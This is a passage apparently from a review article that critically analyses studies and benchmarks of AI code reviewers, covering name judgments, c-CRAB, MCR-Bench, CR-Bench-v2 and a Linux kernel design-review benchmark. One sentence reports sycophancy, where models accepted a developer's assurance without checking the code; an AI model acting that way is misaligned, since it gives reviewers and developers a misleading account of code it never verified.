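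The models gave reasons and sometimes chose the first snippet, so they may well have recognised most of the improvements. But the 91.8% could also reflect a preference for whichever snippet came second, or for longer names and shorter methods, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The researchers ran a tenth of the pairs five times and got mostly stable answers, but a habit of choosing the second snippet would also produce stable answers. Testing for that habit by showing every pair again in reverse order would have taken only 292 more requests.

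The human side of the comparison is also doubtful. The pairs come from the dataset in *MaRV*, which Nunes, Sharma and Figueiredo built with 40 volunteers. A program had detected the refactorings, and the volunteers checked whether each pair represented the named refactoring, such as Rename Variable. They could answer "Agree", "Disagree" or "I don't know". Nobody asked them which version was better. A volunteer who thought a new name was terrible should still have clicked "Agree", because the variable had been renamed.

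The only human preference in the data is that of the developers who made the changes. They presumably thought they were improving the code, and most of the time they were probably right. But Amorim and colleagues give some examples that suggest otherwise. In one from Cyberduck, a file-transfer program, they criticise LLaMA 4 Scout for preferring a refactored version that human reviewers had rejected as redundant, yet the scoring counted that choice as correct. A useful test would need to have people compare the versions without knowing which came first, and to include some renames that made the code worse.

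### Recalculating the agreement between the models

Amorim and colleagues also report "substantial" agreement between the two models, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. Kappa measures agreement between two judges on a scale where 0 means no more than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa calculated from the paper's own counts is much lower.

The researchers report each model's totals and most of the combinations, and the remaining cells follow by subtraction:

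| | LLaMA chose first | LLaMA chose second | LLaMA called a tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini chose first | 0 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-5 mini chose second | 5 | 113 | 16 | 134 |
| GPT-5 mini called a tie | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 121 | 20 | 146 |

The models gave the same answer in 0 + 113 + 2 = 115 pairs, so the observed agreement is 115/146, or 0.788.

To find the agreement expected by chance, multiply the two models' rates for each answer and add the results:

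- First version: 9/146 × 5/146 = 0.002
- Second version: 134/146 × 121/146 = 0.761
- Tie: 3/146 × 20/146 = 0.003

The total is 0.766. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

(0.788 − 0.766) / (1 − 0.766) = 0.022 / 0.234 ≈ 0.09

Two models that picked "second" this often would agree on about 112 of the 146 pairs even if their answers were unrelated. These two agreed on 115. Treating every answer as either "second" or "not second" raises kappa only to 0.12. Both kappa values are far below 0.60, the threshold Amorim and colleagues use for substantial agreement.

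A kappa of 0.09 means that the models rarely singled out the same pairs as exceptions, and they never both preferred the original in the same pair. It doesn't show that they chose at random, because kappa can be low despite high agreement when both judges give the same answer nearly all the time.

The table also shows that both models differed from the human answer in four pairs, not 21 as the paper claims. The paper's figure is impossible because GPT-5 mini differed from the human answer in only 12 pairs altogether. The 21 is probably the number of pairs in which LLaMA 4 Scout alone did so. This undermines the paper's explanation that contextual blindness caused both models to fail in those 21 pairs, especially as the paper assigns only 13 pairs to that category.

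LLaMA 4 Scout scored 82.9% to GPT-5 mini's 91.8% because it called 20 ties, while GPT-5 mini called three. It chose the original name less often than GPT-5 mini did, five times against nine. A tie may be the most sensible answer for a trivial rename, so the gap does not show that GPT-5 mini judges names better.

### Noticing a bad name without seeing a better one

A model could get a perfect score on a fair version of this test and still not be a good reviewer of names. The test measures recognising, which means choosing the better of two supplied names. A reviewer also has to volunteer, which means picking out a bad name from all the others in a diff and deciding that it is worth a comment, without being told that there is a problem. Random guessing is right half the time when there are two options and no ties, but almost never when one name in fifty is bad, and every wrong guess wastes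 a programmer's time.

Simões and Venson (2025), in *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, came fairly close to testing this. They replaced the variable and method names in twelve Java classes from the OpenJDK project with the names of vegetables and spices, such as `potato` and `parsley`. Between October 2024 and March 2025, they asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to score each class for readability from 0 to 100 and briefly explain the score. The prompt didn't mention names.

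Each model scored each class ten times, producing 1,080 explanations for the original code and 1,080 for the vegetable version. Complaints about poor names rose from 4 to 890. The models detected the poor names without seeing the originals, and they almost never criticized names that were fine. SonarQube, a widely used tool that checks code against fixed rules, gave the same results for both versions.

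The models differed a lot in how much bad names lowered their readability scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut its scores by 20% to 78% and put ten of the twelve classes in the "unreadable" range. GPT-4o left three scores unchanged and still rated all twelve classes as readable. A model can therefore detect bad names but give them little weight, and in a code review it could then approve the change.

This is the best available evidence that models can criticise names without being asked to, but the conditions were very favourable. A request for a readability score is likely to prompt comments on names, and any reviewer would notice a class full of vegetable names. A mismatch like the one in Flink is much harder to spot among dozens of good names.

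Models disagree about which names are bad when the names are realistic and the question is direct. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Analyzing and Improving Method Names*, Larsen, Wong and Peruma (2025) gave methods from scientists' Jupyter notebooks to four models and asked them to judge each name against good software engineering practice and correct it if needed. All four gave usable answers for 496 methods.

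| Model | Original names kept |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 32.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 27.4% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 7.1% |

Since all the models judged the same names, either Gemini failed to flag hundreds of bad ones or LLaMA flagged hundreds of good ones. Larsen and colleagues did not have people rate the suggestions, so their data don't show which.

The examples suggest that at least some of the changes were unnecessary. The models tended to start names with a verb, especially "calculate", and to spell out abbreviations. They turned `MSE` into `calculate_mean_squared_error`, although MSE is a standard abbreviation in statistics and machine learning. Several replaced "get" with a synonym such as "retrieve". When LLaMA changed a name, the new one had on average 93% more characters. Given the mixed evidence on full words and abbreviations, it isn't obvious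 that these names would help the scientists who use them.

All four models gave the same final name in 78 cases, or 15.7%. LLaMA kept only 35 of the original names, so at least 43 of the 78 were new names that the four models produced independently. Those 43 are about 9% of all the methods, which is higher than the median chance that two developers in Feitelson and colleagues' study would agree. The comparison is loose because the models could see the code and the old name. But it suggests that models tend to choose similar names, so a second AI reviewer suggesting the same name adds little independent confirmation.

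LLaMA's tendency to rename is the opposite of GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour in Crupi and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models and code, but they also posed the question differently. GPT-4 Turbo could answer "ok", while Larsen and colleagues gave their models a field for a corrected name. How often an AI reviewer flags names may therefore depend as much on its instructions as on the names.

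Some newer tools suggest new names without judging which existing names are bad. In *Multi-Agent Coordinated Rename Refactoring* (2026), AI agents search a file for identifiers within a declared scope, suggest new names for them, and use the editor's refactoring commands to check that each rename is valid. The developer then accepts or rejects each one. This saves tedious work once someone has decided that a group of names should change, but it doesn't test whether a model would have raised the issue in a review.

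Bad names can also mislead the AI reviewer. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) describes experiments that make a program's names progressively worse while keeping its structure and behaviour the same, and test whether models' answers move in the direction the misleading names suggest. A reviewer that wrongly assumes `get_prediction` returns a prediction will not report the name, and may also misjudge the code that calls it.

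A test of whether a tool raises naming concerns unprompted has to count false alarms as well as catches. The clearest example is a twelve-year-old study by Allamanis and colleagues, who built NATURALIZE, a statistical tool that learns a project's coding conventions and flags names and formatting that would be unusual there. They took 500 methods from ten Java projects, changed one name in roughly a third of them, changed some spacing in another third, and left the rest alone. With a threshold set to wrongly reject no more than 5% of the unchanged methods, NATURALIZE caught 40% of the altered ones, and it did somewhat worse on names than on spacing. The language-model experiments covered here don't report both rates for realistic bad names in a diff, so we can't tell whether a model that raises more naming concerns is finding more problems or just raising more false alarms.

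## Benchmarks built from human review comments

Crupi and colleagues had to compare comments by hand to find out whether ChatGPT and a person had recommended the same thing. Manual comparison is slow and uncertain for a benchmark that people want to rerun on every new tool. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, c-CRAB, automates the decision by turning each human comment into a test of the code. If an AI reviewer's comments lead to code that passes the test, the benchmark counts the human concern as raised.

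### From a comment to a test

One of the comments comes from python-telegram-bot, a library for writing chat bots. A pull request added a check to reject keyboard layouts with more than two dimensions. The reviewer noticed that the new line looked inside the first row before making sure that it was a row, so the function would crash on the input `[1]` instead of rejecting it. c-CRAB handles this comment in four steps:

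1. GPT-5.2 reads the human comment, the diff, and the file as it was before and after the author dealt with the comment. It then writes a test that must fail on the earlier version and pass on the later one. Here the test calls the function with `[1]` and expects the answer `False`.
2. The AI reviewer receives the original pull request and its description, and writes its own comments.
3. A coding agent, Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, revises the code using only the AI reviewer's comments.
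4. The computer runs the test on the revised code.

Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, warned about the same crash, and the revised code passed. The two comments share so little wording that their score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlapping phrases, is zero.

This is a behavioural test, which runs the code and checks the result. Only 42 of c-CRAB's 234 tests are behavioural. The other 192 are structural tests, which mostly check the source text, for example for a particular type or function name. "Structural" describes how the test works, and the review comment it is based on need not be about structure.

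Structural tests are much stricter about what counts as a match. In PostHog, an analytics product, a pull request added a field for a list of column names as a `CharField` with a limit of 200 characters. The reviewer asked for `TextField`, which has no such limit, because somebody "might want to put three 60-character-long columns here". Claude Code also objected to the limit, warning that long names might get cut off or fail to save. It suggested either documenting the limit or raising it to 400, the limit on a similar field. The coding agent raised the limit. The test checked for `TextField`, so it failed, and c-CRAB recorded a miss.

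Zhang and colleagues defend this result by arguing that `TextField` solves the underlying problem, while a higher limit only postpones it. A language model used as a judge classified the two comments as the same concern, which they see as a weakness of such judges. But that classification seems right for measuring whether AI reviewers raise the concerns that people raise, because Claude Code found the same fault in the same line, though it proposed a weaker remedy.

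The human comment isn't an ideal standard here either. In the line that the paper prints, the limit applies to each name in the list separately, so three 60-character names would fit easily. Claude Code's concern that a single name might exceed 200 characters is more accurate.

### Four tools on 234 tests

Zhang and colleagues ran four tools on the 184 pull requests that the tests came from. They don't say which models the tools used for reviewing.

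| Tool | Comments per pull request | Behavioural tests passed | Structural tests passed | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |
| At least one of the four | | | | 41.5% |

Claude Code, PR-Agent and Codex each passed 16 of the 42 behavioural tests (38.1%), and Devin passed 13. With so few tests, the true pass rate for the three tied tools could be from about 25% to 53%, so the tie is weak evidence that they perform equally well. The tools differed far more on the structural tests, where Claude Code passed 59 and Codex 31.

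The number of comments probably explains some of that difference. A tool that writes more comments has more chances to raise the human reviewer's concern, and c-CRAB doesn't penalize comments that miss. Codex passed about 15 tests per hundred comments, and Claude Code passed about 6. But Devin wrote as many comments as Claude Code and passed 17 fewer tests, so the number of comments doesn't explain the whole difference.

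Zhang and colleagues also sorted the tests by the subject of the human comment. The tools did best on robustness (handling of unusual inputs) and functional correctness. They did badly on documentation and on design, which the paper defines narrowly as interaction with other code. On maintainability, which includes readability and code organisation, the tools' pass rates ranged from 7.9% to 27.0%. The tools also commented on documentation, design and maintainability much less often than people did, and on robustness and testing more often. Their low recall on design-level concerns differs from the result in Crupi and colleagues' study, where GPT-4 Turbo missed human concerns of every kind at similar rates.

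The paper's explanation is that design, documentation and maintainability depend on conventions that a project has built up and rarely written down, while a robustness problem is usually visible in the changed lines. In its example, a reviewer for Lightning, a framework for training neural networks, asked a contributor to write `os.getenv('COLAB_GPU')` instead of `IS_COLAB`, to be consistent with the existing code. Zhang and colleagues recommend that projects record such conventions in style guides or in files written for AI tools.

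This is plausible, but they didn't test it by giving the tools those rules. Their example also suggests that some of these "unwritten" conventions are visible in the code. The preferred form was already in the repository, so a tool that searched for "COLAB" might have found it.

The tests could account for part of the gap. A behavioural test for a crash accepts any fix that produces the right outcome, but a design concern usually has several acceptable fixes, and a test that looks for one of them in the source text will reject the others. Some of the low score on design may therefore come from cases like the one in PostHog, where the tool identified the problem but suggested a different fix. Two of the researchers checked 50 tests against the original comments. They agreed with each other 84% of the time and found that some tests were too closely tied to one particular fix.

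### The four tools miss the same things

Together, the four tools passed 41.5% of the tests. If their successes had been unrelated, they would have passed about 69%, because the chance of all four missing a given concern would have been 0.68 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.77, or about 31%. The tools' individual passes add up to 234 but cover only 97 different tests. No tool passed the other 137 tests.

Overly strict tests would produce some of this pattern, since a test that accepts only one of several reasonable fixes will usually fail every tool. The tools also share a coding agent, which could misread all their comments in the same way. Still, the result suggests that adding a second AI reviewer may do little to catch what the first one misses. *AACR-Bench* is more encouraging. Three models found the same comment in only 11 cases, and many of the other comments were found by only one model, which the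 paper treats as a reason to combine models. However, that benchmark adds further comments to the original human ones, so it partly measures how much AI reviewers vary in what they notice beyond the human comments.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how many c-CRAB tests the coding agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, would pass if it were only told to improve the code. The agent might fix some of the problems without a review, and each tool would then get credit for those fixes.

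### What the filters removed

c-CRAB started from an existing dataset of pull requests, SWE-CARE, and kept fewer than a fifth of the human comments.

| Stage | Comments left |
|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1,313 |
| GPT-5.2 keeps specific comments that a test could verify | 595 |
| GPT-5.2 manages to write a working test | 481 |
| The coding agent passes the test when given the human comment | 234 |

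The first filter rightly removed thanks and questions. It also removed concerns that no test can reliably check, including many design-level ones. "Can we find a clearer name?" has no single right answer to test for, and "do we need this?" is even harder to test. A comment that leads the author to withdraw the whole change is always excluded, because there is no later version of the code that could pass the test.

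The last stage removed more than half of the comments that already had a working test, because the coding agent didn't produce code that passed even when given the human comment. Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to include this step, since they wanted to attribute failures to the review and not to the agent. But it favours comments that spell out the fix over comments that describe a problem and leave the solution to the programmer. They report only the totals for each stage, so readers can't tell which kinds of comment were removed most often. The 234 remaining comments are probably more concrete than human design comments in general, and so make human design comments look easier to match than they are.

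The filtering also explains the 100% that the paper gives for human reviewers. Zhang and colleagues threw out every human comment that failed to produce passing code. "Human" in the results table refers to the same 234 comments that the tests came from, so its score had to be 100%. They call the difference between 100% and 32.1% a clear gap between human and automated review, but they did not test any human reviewers on the benchmark.

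They warn that a low pass rate doesn't make a review useless. Two annotators judged 77 of 92 AI comments (84%) on six of the pull requests to be useful, meaning that the comment pointed out a valid issue or suggested an improvement. That is about twice the 43% that Crupi and colleagues called meaningful for GPT-4 Turbo, and newer tools may well be that much better. But the standard is generous. If 84% of everything the four tools wrote was useful, each pull request would have received about 16 useful comments, some of them duplicates. The people whose comments are in the benchmark had left one or two. A maintainer might agree that most of the 16 were valid and still not want to deal with them.

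### The missing second reviewer

Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how well a second developer would score by reviewing the same 184 pull requests without seeing the first reviewer's comments. Claude Code's 32.1% would be close to human performance if that developer's comments led to passes on 35% of the tests, but far behind if the figure were 80%. No other study covered here has measured this for ordinary pull requests.

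In older research on software inspections, where people search a document or program for defects, some researchers roughly estimate how many defects remain from how much the inspectors' lists overlap. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), these estimates assume that when many defects appear on only one inspector's list, the total number is high and many have not been found.

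For instance, one reviewer lists ten problems, and a second lists eight, including four of the first reviewer's ten. If the two worked independently, the second probably found about 40% of all the problems, which puts the total at about 20.

*A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) reports that inspections found a median of 30% of defects, and a mean of 34%, across the studies it collected. If a typical reviewer finds about 30% of all the problems, a second reviewer should repeat about 30% of what the first one said. On this basis, Claude Code did about as well as a second human reviewer would have.

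That conclusion is very uncertain. The individual results in the survey range from 8.5% to 92.7%, which is wide enough to support nearly any view of AI reviewers. Every reviewer notices obvious problems, so two people will overlap more than the independence assumption predicts. The inspection studies counted defects, whereas the reviewer of a pull request also decides whether a name or a duplicated function is worth mentioning. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues' experiment with planted problems has the same limitation.

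People disagree a lot even when they only have to judge a finding they are given. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), five reviewers judged whether reported mismatches between a specification and a program were genuine. On the 18 findings that all five decided, two reviewers agreed 61% of the time on average, and kappa was only 0.13. They were most divided over what users see, with ten findings about screens and navigation receiving 24 votes for "genuine" and 24 for "false positive". In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), three experts classified 60 review comments by GPT-5.2 as identifying a known bug, making some other valid suggestion, or being noise. Two experts agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments, depending on the pair.

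If experts can't agree on whether a comment is valid, they are unlikely to write the same comments unprompted, and their comments probably overlap less on design than on crashes. The tools do poorly on design in c-CRAB, but a second human reviewer might also miss some of the design concerns that the first one raised.

c-CRAB would make this fairly easy to measure. Researchers could pay developers to review the 184 pull requests, pass their comments to the same coding agent, and run the same tests. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, recommend something similar for future benchmarks, which should collect several reviews of each change from different experienced reviewers and accept a match with any of them.

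### Structure, names and interfaces in MCR-Bench

*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MCR-Bench, a larger benchmark with a smaller gap between design and defects. It contains 2,269 review tasks in five programming languages. Language models extracted the problems that human reviewers had raised, and experienced developers checked them. GPT-5.2 Pro judged whether a tested model's comments identified each problem. A comment can therefore count even if it proposes a different remedy for the same problem, whereas a structural test in c-CRAB would often reject that remedy.

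The categories are close to those of Mäntylä and Lassenius, so the results separate organisation (moving, splitting or extracting code) from solution approach and from interfaces. Names are in the same category as code comments, README text and the wording of error messages. The table shows the fraction of human-raised problems that each of three models identified, and the average for all seven models.

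| Type of problem | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing checks | 65% | 65% | 59% | 56% |
| Logic | 65% | 58% | 53% | 50% |
| Interfaces | 58% | 53% | 50% | 45% |
| Names, comments and other text | 59% | 52% | 51% | 43% |
| Solution approach | 59% | 50% | 51% | 42% |
| Organisation | 57% | 48% | 45% | 39% |

The models found local defects most often, as in c-CRAB, and organisation problems least often. But the gap depends heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 found missing checks only 8 percentage points more often than organisation problems. Kimi K2 found 48% of missing checks and 20% of organisation problems, and Qwen3 Max found 54% and 26%. The general claim that AI reviewers see bugs and overlook structure therefore fits Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Max much better than it fits Claude Haiku 4.5.

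These rates are about twice as high as c-CRAB's, and the main reason may be that the models could read part of the answer. MCR-Bench follows each pull request through several rounds of review, and the prompt includes the discussion so far. If a reviewer writes in the first round that a method belongs in another class, and the author hasn't moved it by the second, the complaint is in the prompt and a model can score a hit by repeating it. This makes the benchmark a reasonable test of whether a model can keep track of a review, but a poor test of whether it would have raised the concern itself. Zheng and colleagues don't give separate hit rates for problems that a reviewer was raising for the first time, which would be the closest equivalent to the recall reported in the other studies.

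Their results for PR-Agent are consistent with this. Recall fell from 56% to 34% when GPT-5.2 ran inside PR-Agent, and from 63% to 27% when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. PR-Agent is built to review the current diff once, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that it loses information from earlier rounds. If so, much of the models' score without PR-Agent came from that information. But PR-Agent also changes the prompt in other ways, so the drop doesn't measure how much the information contributed.

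The error analysis gives some support to Zhang and colleagues' explanation based on project conventions. Four programmers sorted the models' mistakes by cause and attributed 22% of the false alarms to not knowing the conventions of the project or its field. Among the problems that the models missed, 23% depended on connections between files or effects elsewhere in the system. Another 6.5% were cases of sycophancy, in which the model accepted a developer's assurance without checking the code.

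### Bugs that human reviewers had let through

CR-Bench-v2 is built from bug reports rather than human review comments. Pereira and colleagues started from SWE-Bench, a collection of real bug reports and their fixes from open-source Python projects. They traced the faulty lines back to the pull request that introduced them and asked whether an AI reviewer would have caught the bug at that point. They tested nine systems on 174 such pull requests.

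CR-Bench-v2 has the opposite bias to c-CRAB, where people score 100% because the benchmark consists of what they noticed. Every bug in CR-Bench-v2 got into the project, so the original reviewers, if there were any, had presumably missed it. GPT-5.2 found 33.0% of the bugs when it could reread its own review to look for what it had missed, and GPT-5-mini found 33.7%. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, found 21.6%, and the commercial product Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. Pereira and colleagues stress that even the best systems miss two thirds of the bugs. But those systems also found a third of the bugs that people had missed, although the fixes are public and some of the models may have seen them in training.

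The benchmark provides almost no evidence about design concerns. Its "structural" bugs, 144 of the 174, are errors in control flow and logic rather than design, such as a wrong condition or an unreachable branch. The filter that selected the bugs discarded refactoring and documentation, and the reviewers had instructions to ignore style. The category closest to design covers interfaces, integration and whole-system behaviour. GPT-5.2 found 29.8% of the bugs in this category and GPT-5-mini found 36.8%, but with only 19 bugs, neither figure differs meaningfully from the overall rate. The benchmark also includes only interfaces that failed, because an interface that works but confuses everyone who calls it, like the `flag` parameter in the invented pull request, would never have led to this kind of bug report.

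Pereira and colleagues used three language models to judge which AI comments were useful. DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 41.7% of GPT-5-mini's comments useful, while GPT-5.4 rated 97.5% of the same comments useful. This is the study's most useful result for the other benchmarks, because it shows that a usefulness rate clearly depends on who is judging and how strictly. Zhang and colleagues' 84% usefulness rate came from human judges, who may be more consistent.

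The results from these two benchmarks do not cover the strongest models of late 2026. The newest general-purpose models among the named reviewers are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B. Claude Haiku 4.5, which did best in MCR-Bench, was the smallest and cheapest type of Claude model at its release. The reviewers that Pereira and colleagues built could not run code or search the repository.

### No benchmark for splitting a change

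Testing newer models on the existing benchmarks would not fill the gaps in what those benchmarks cover. Khan and colleagues surveyed 104 papers on code review from 2015 to the end of 2025 and identified 31 distinct datasets from the large language model era. None of the 31 tests whether a model can recognise that a pull request mixes unrelated concerns and should be split, or whether it can distinguish refactoring from a change in behaviour. None tests, as a separate task, whether a model can work out which other parts of a system a change will affect.

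Of the 60 datasets from before large language models, 16 (27%) tested some form of understanding a code change, compared with one of the 31 later ones (3%). The proportion that tested peer review itself, such as writing comments or locating faults, rose from 23% to 71%. Khan and colleagues suggest that researchers may now treat understanding as part of writing a review and no longer measure it separately, though they haven't tested this. If a benchmark scores only the finished comments, a model that misunderstood the purpose of a change can still do well by finding a missing check.

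The same shift appears in naming. One of the older datasets uses 13,537 Java methods to test whether a tool can detect names that don't fit what the method does. That is much closer to the skill a reviewer needs than the corresponding category in MCR-Bench, which gives the same credit for catching a misspelled README as for catching a misleading method name.

c-CRAB, MCR-Bench and CR-Bench-v2 all appeared after the survey's cut-off, and they leave the gap open. MCR-Bench includes only merged pull requests whose authors revised the code in response to reviewers. CR-Bench-v2 needs a bug that somebody later fixed, and c-CRAB needs a revised version that passes a test. A benchmark for whether a change should exist would have to include pull requests that authors abandoned or maintainers rejected, along with evidence of why, since many pull requests die only because nobody had time to finish them.

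## Design and interface decisions in Linux kernel review

Zhang and colleagues attributed their tools' low scores on design to conventions that projects rarely write down. This explanation can be tested on the Linux kernel because its developers discuss proposed changes by public email, with archives going back years. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) turned part of this archive into a searchable record of past design decisions and measured whether an AI reviewer with access to it raised more of the concerns that human reviewers had raised.

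A kernel developer emails a patch, or a series of related patches, to a mailing list. The maintainers of the code it changes reply, often line by line, and the developer sends new versions until the maintainers accept the change or the developer gives up. Zhou and colleagues studied the mailing list for memory management, the part of the kernel that allocates memory to programs. They looked for design trade-offs, which are choices between approaches that would all work but have different advantages.

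### From a security fix to a decision case

In November 2025, Deepanshu Kartikey sent a six-line fix for a security bug. Kartikey (2025), in *[PATCH] mm/memfd* explains that when a program created an in-memory file using huge pages (memory blocks much larger than usual), the program could receive pages that still contained old kernel data. The patch overwrote each page with zeros using `folio_zero_range()`.

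The reviewers agreed that the kernel had to clear the pages, but David Hildenbrand suggested a different function, `folio_zero_user()`, because it is optimized for huge pages. Oscar Salvador agreed because the kernel's other code for this job already used it. Kartikey switched to it and sent a second version the same day.

Zhou and colleagues call the record of such an exchange a decision case. Based on their account of this patch, its parts would be roughly as follows:

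| Part of the case | In this patch |
|---|---|
| Problem | How should the kernel clear a huge page before a program can read it? |
| Code-pattern trigger | New code hands out huge pages that may contain old data |
| Options, with conditions, pros and cons | `folio_zero_range()` clears memory faster; `folio_zero_user()` pauses so that other tasks can run |
| Decision | `folio_zero_user()` |
| Rationale | Responsiveness, depending on page size and kernel settings |

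The reviewers never mentioned this trade-off between speed and responsiveness. They wanted a function that suited huge pages and matched the existing code. An AI reviewer that recommended the function the existing code used would have raised exactly Salvador's concern, but it might not match a reference answer about responsiveness. It would not have needed to know about past discussions, because the existing code was in the repository.

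In the same thread, Hildenbrand raised a larger design concern. The function Kartikey was fixing largely duplicated another one, and Hildenbrand asked whether the two could share code. Salvador offered to look into it, while Kartikey kept his patch to the immediate bugs.

### How often maintainers choose between alternatives

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to extract decision cases. The model read each email with the one it replied to and listed every separate technical suggestion. It labelled each suggestion as refining an earlier one, proposing an alternative to it, or raising a new question. Refinements and alternatives stayed in the same case as the earlier suggestion, and each new question started a new case. A sample of 600 threads, 100 from each year from 2021 to 2026, produced 1,774 cases.

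Ten developers rated 50 of the cases and gave them average scores of 3.6 out of 4 for correctness and 3.4 for completeness. The raters knew the basics of operating systems, but not necessarily of kernel development, so they may not have noticed when a rationale was plausible but no reviewer had given it.

Three other models (GPT-6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5) labelled the cases by majority vote. About 60% of threads contained at least one design trade-off. In 34%, at least one case dealt with a problem that an earlier thread had addressed. Each thread contains about three cases, so the proportions of individual cases are probably lower. Zhou and colleagues checked how well the models agreed with each other, but not whether people would have assigned the same labels. The 34% may be too low, since the models compared each case with only the eight most similar earlier ones.

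El Zanaty found design comments in roughly one third of OpenStack reviews. The 60% is well above that, but the definition here is broader. It covers any choice between plausible alternatives that takes technical reasoning or knowledge of the project to settle.

### A benchmark of 79 trade-offs

For their benchmark, Zhou and colleagues started with 6,542 threads from January 2025 to August 2026. They kept a decision case only if people had discussed at least two real alternatives, some version of the patch had entered the kernel, and its final design differed meaningfully from the author's first version. Two models and then two people checked the candidates. This left 79 trade-offs in 72 patch series.

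Patches that maintainers rejected outright are therefore missing, as they are from the pull request benchmarks. Cases where maintainers considered an alternative but decided the author was right are also missing.

Each AI reviewer received the patch series, the kernel's code from that time, and an instruction to look for design tensions or trade-offs. That instruction makes the task easier than ordinary review, where a tool has to raise design concerns without being prompted to look for them.

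Three models judged whether each finding matched a reference trade-off exactly (1 point), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). Recall is the average of the best score for each reference trade-off, and the paper defines precision as the average of the best score for each finding. For example, if an AI reviewer writes five findings on a patch series with one reference trade-off, and one finding partly matches it, recall is 0.5 and precision is 0.5/5, or 0.1. The F1 score, which combines them, is 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17.

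The other four findings score zero even if a maintainer would have welcomed them, so the paper's precision measures only agreement with people.

Two people also scored 100 pairs of findings and references, and their scores had a correlation of 0.945 with the models' scores. However, most randomly chosen pairs are probably obvious mismatches, which makes high agreement easier to reach.

The table shows results for reviewers running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The last five rows use OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with different kinds of access to discussions from 2021 to 2024.

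| AI reviewer | Precision against human concerns | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 0.136 | 0.236 | 0.173 |
| Codex | 0.173 | 0.272 | 0.211 |
| OpenCodeReview | 0.087 | 0.274 | 0.132 |
| Sashiko | 0.151 | 0.363 | 0.213 |
| OpenCode with keyword search of old emails | 0.155 | 0.226 | 0.184 |
| OpenCode with the eight most similar old emails | 0.183 | 0.249 | 0.211 |
| OpenCode with decision cases | 0.159 | 0.217 | 0.184 |
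| OpenCode with decision cases sorted by type of code | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| DesignLore (sorted cases, planning and checking) | 0.189 | 0.411 | 0.259 |

Without access to past discussions, OpenCode's recall of 0.236 corresponds to matching about 19 of the 79 trade-offs exactly, or 37 partly. The best reviewer without the archive was Sashiko, which the Linux Foundation's developers built specifically for the kernel. Its first review stage looks for architectural flaws and breakages in public interfaces, so the tool's low recall isn't due only to a lack of instructions to consider design.

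Sashiko's developers report that, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 53.6% of the bugs in a test based on 1,000 recent fixes. This is higher than its recall on design trade-offs, but the tests used different models and scoring.

Recall varied widely with the model used. Sashiko's ranged from 0.228 with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.509 with DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, and DesignLore reached 0.649 with that same DeepSeek model. But DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash had also helped select the 79 trade-offs and was one of the three judges, so it may have had an advantage. Some of the models may also have seen the public discussions in training. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 for labelling and judging but not for reviewing, so the results may understate what the best tools of late 2026 can do.

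### Does the model lack history or fail to use it?

DesignLore, Zhou and colleagues' own tool, gives OpenCode the decision cases, a taxonomy that sorts them by the kind of code that triggers them, and a procedure for using them. The agent reads the patch and looks for similar past situations. It then lists possible design concerns, with the alternatives and the conditions under which each would apply. Finally, it checks every concern against the current code and drops those that don't hold.

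Access to the project's history did not help much by itself, which suggests that a lack of history is not the main reason AI reviewers miss design concerns. With the cases and the taxonomy, F1 rose from 0.173 to 0.192 because a larger share of the agent's findings matched a human concern, but recall fell from 0.236 to 0.207. Old emails made almost no difference to recall. Adding the planning and checking procedure to the cases and taxonomy doubled recall to 0.411.

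This favours the other explanation, that the model has the history available but doesn't apply it. However, Zhou and colleagues never tested the procedure without the archive. An agent that had to list possible design concerns and check each one might have done nearly as well with no past cases. Sashiko, which also works in stages, closed about three quarters of the gap in recall between OpenCode and DesignLore without the archive, though its kernel-specific prompts gave it some project knowledge.

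Some of the gain may also come from OpenCode writing more findings. If each matched trade-off corresponded to a single finding, the scores imply that OpenCode wrote about 137 findings by itself, 91 with the sorted cases, and 172 with the full procedure. Precision also rose slightly, so the extra findings weren't just padding. The planning step seems to have made the agent raise concerns more readily, whereas the history alone made it more selective.

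The archive may not have contained the relevant history. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of the 79 trade-offs had an earlier case in the archive, and by their own estimate only about a third of threads revisit an earlier problem. In their main example, the relevant history they present for Kartikey's patch is an April 2025 discussion in which a reviewer proposed clearing memory in batches with pauses. The archive that DesignLore searched ended in 2024, so the tool they tested could not have found that discussion.

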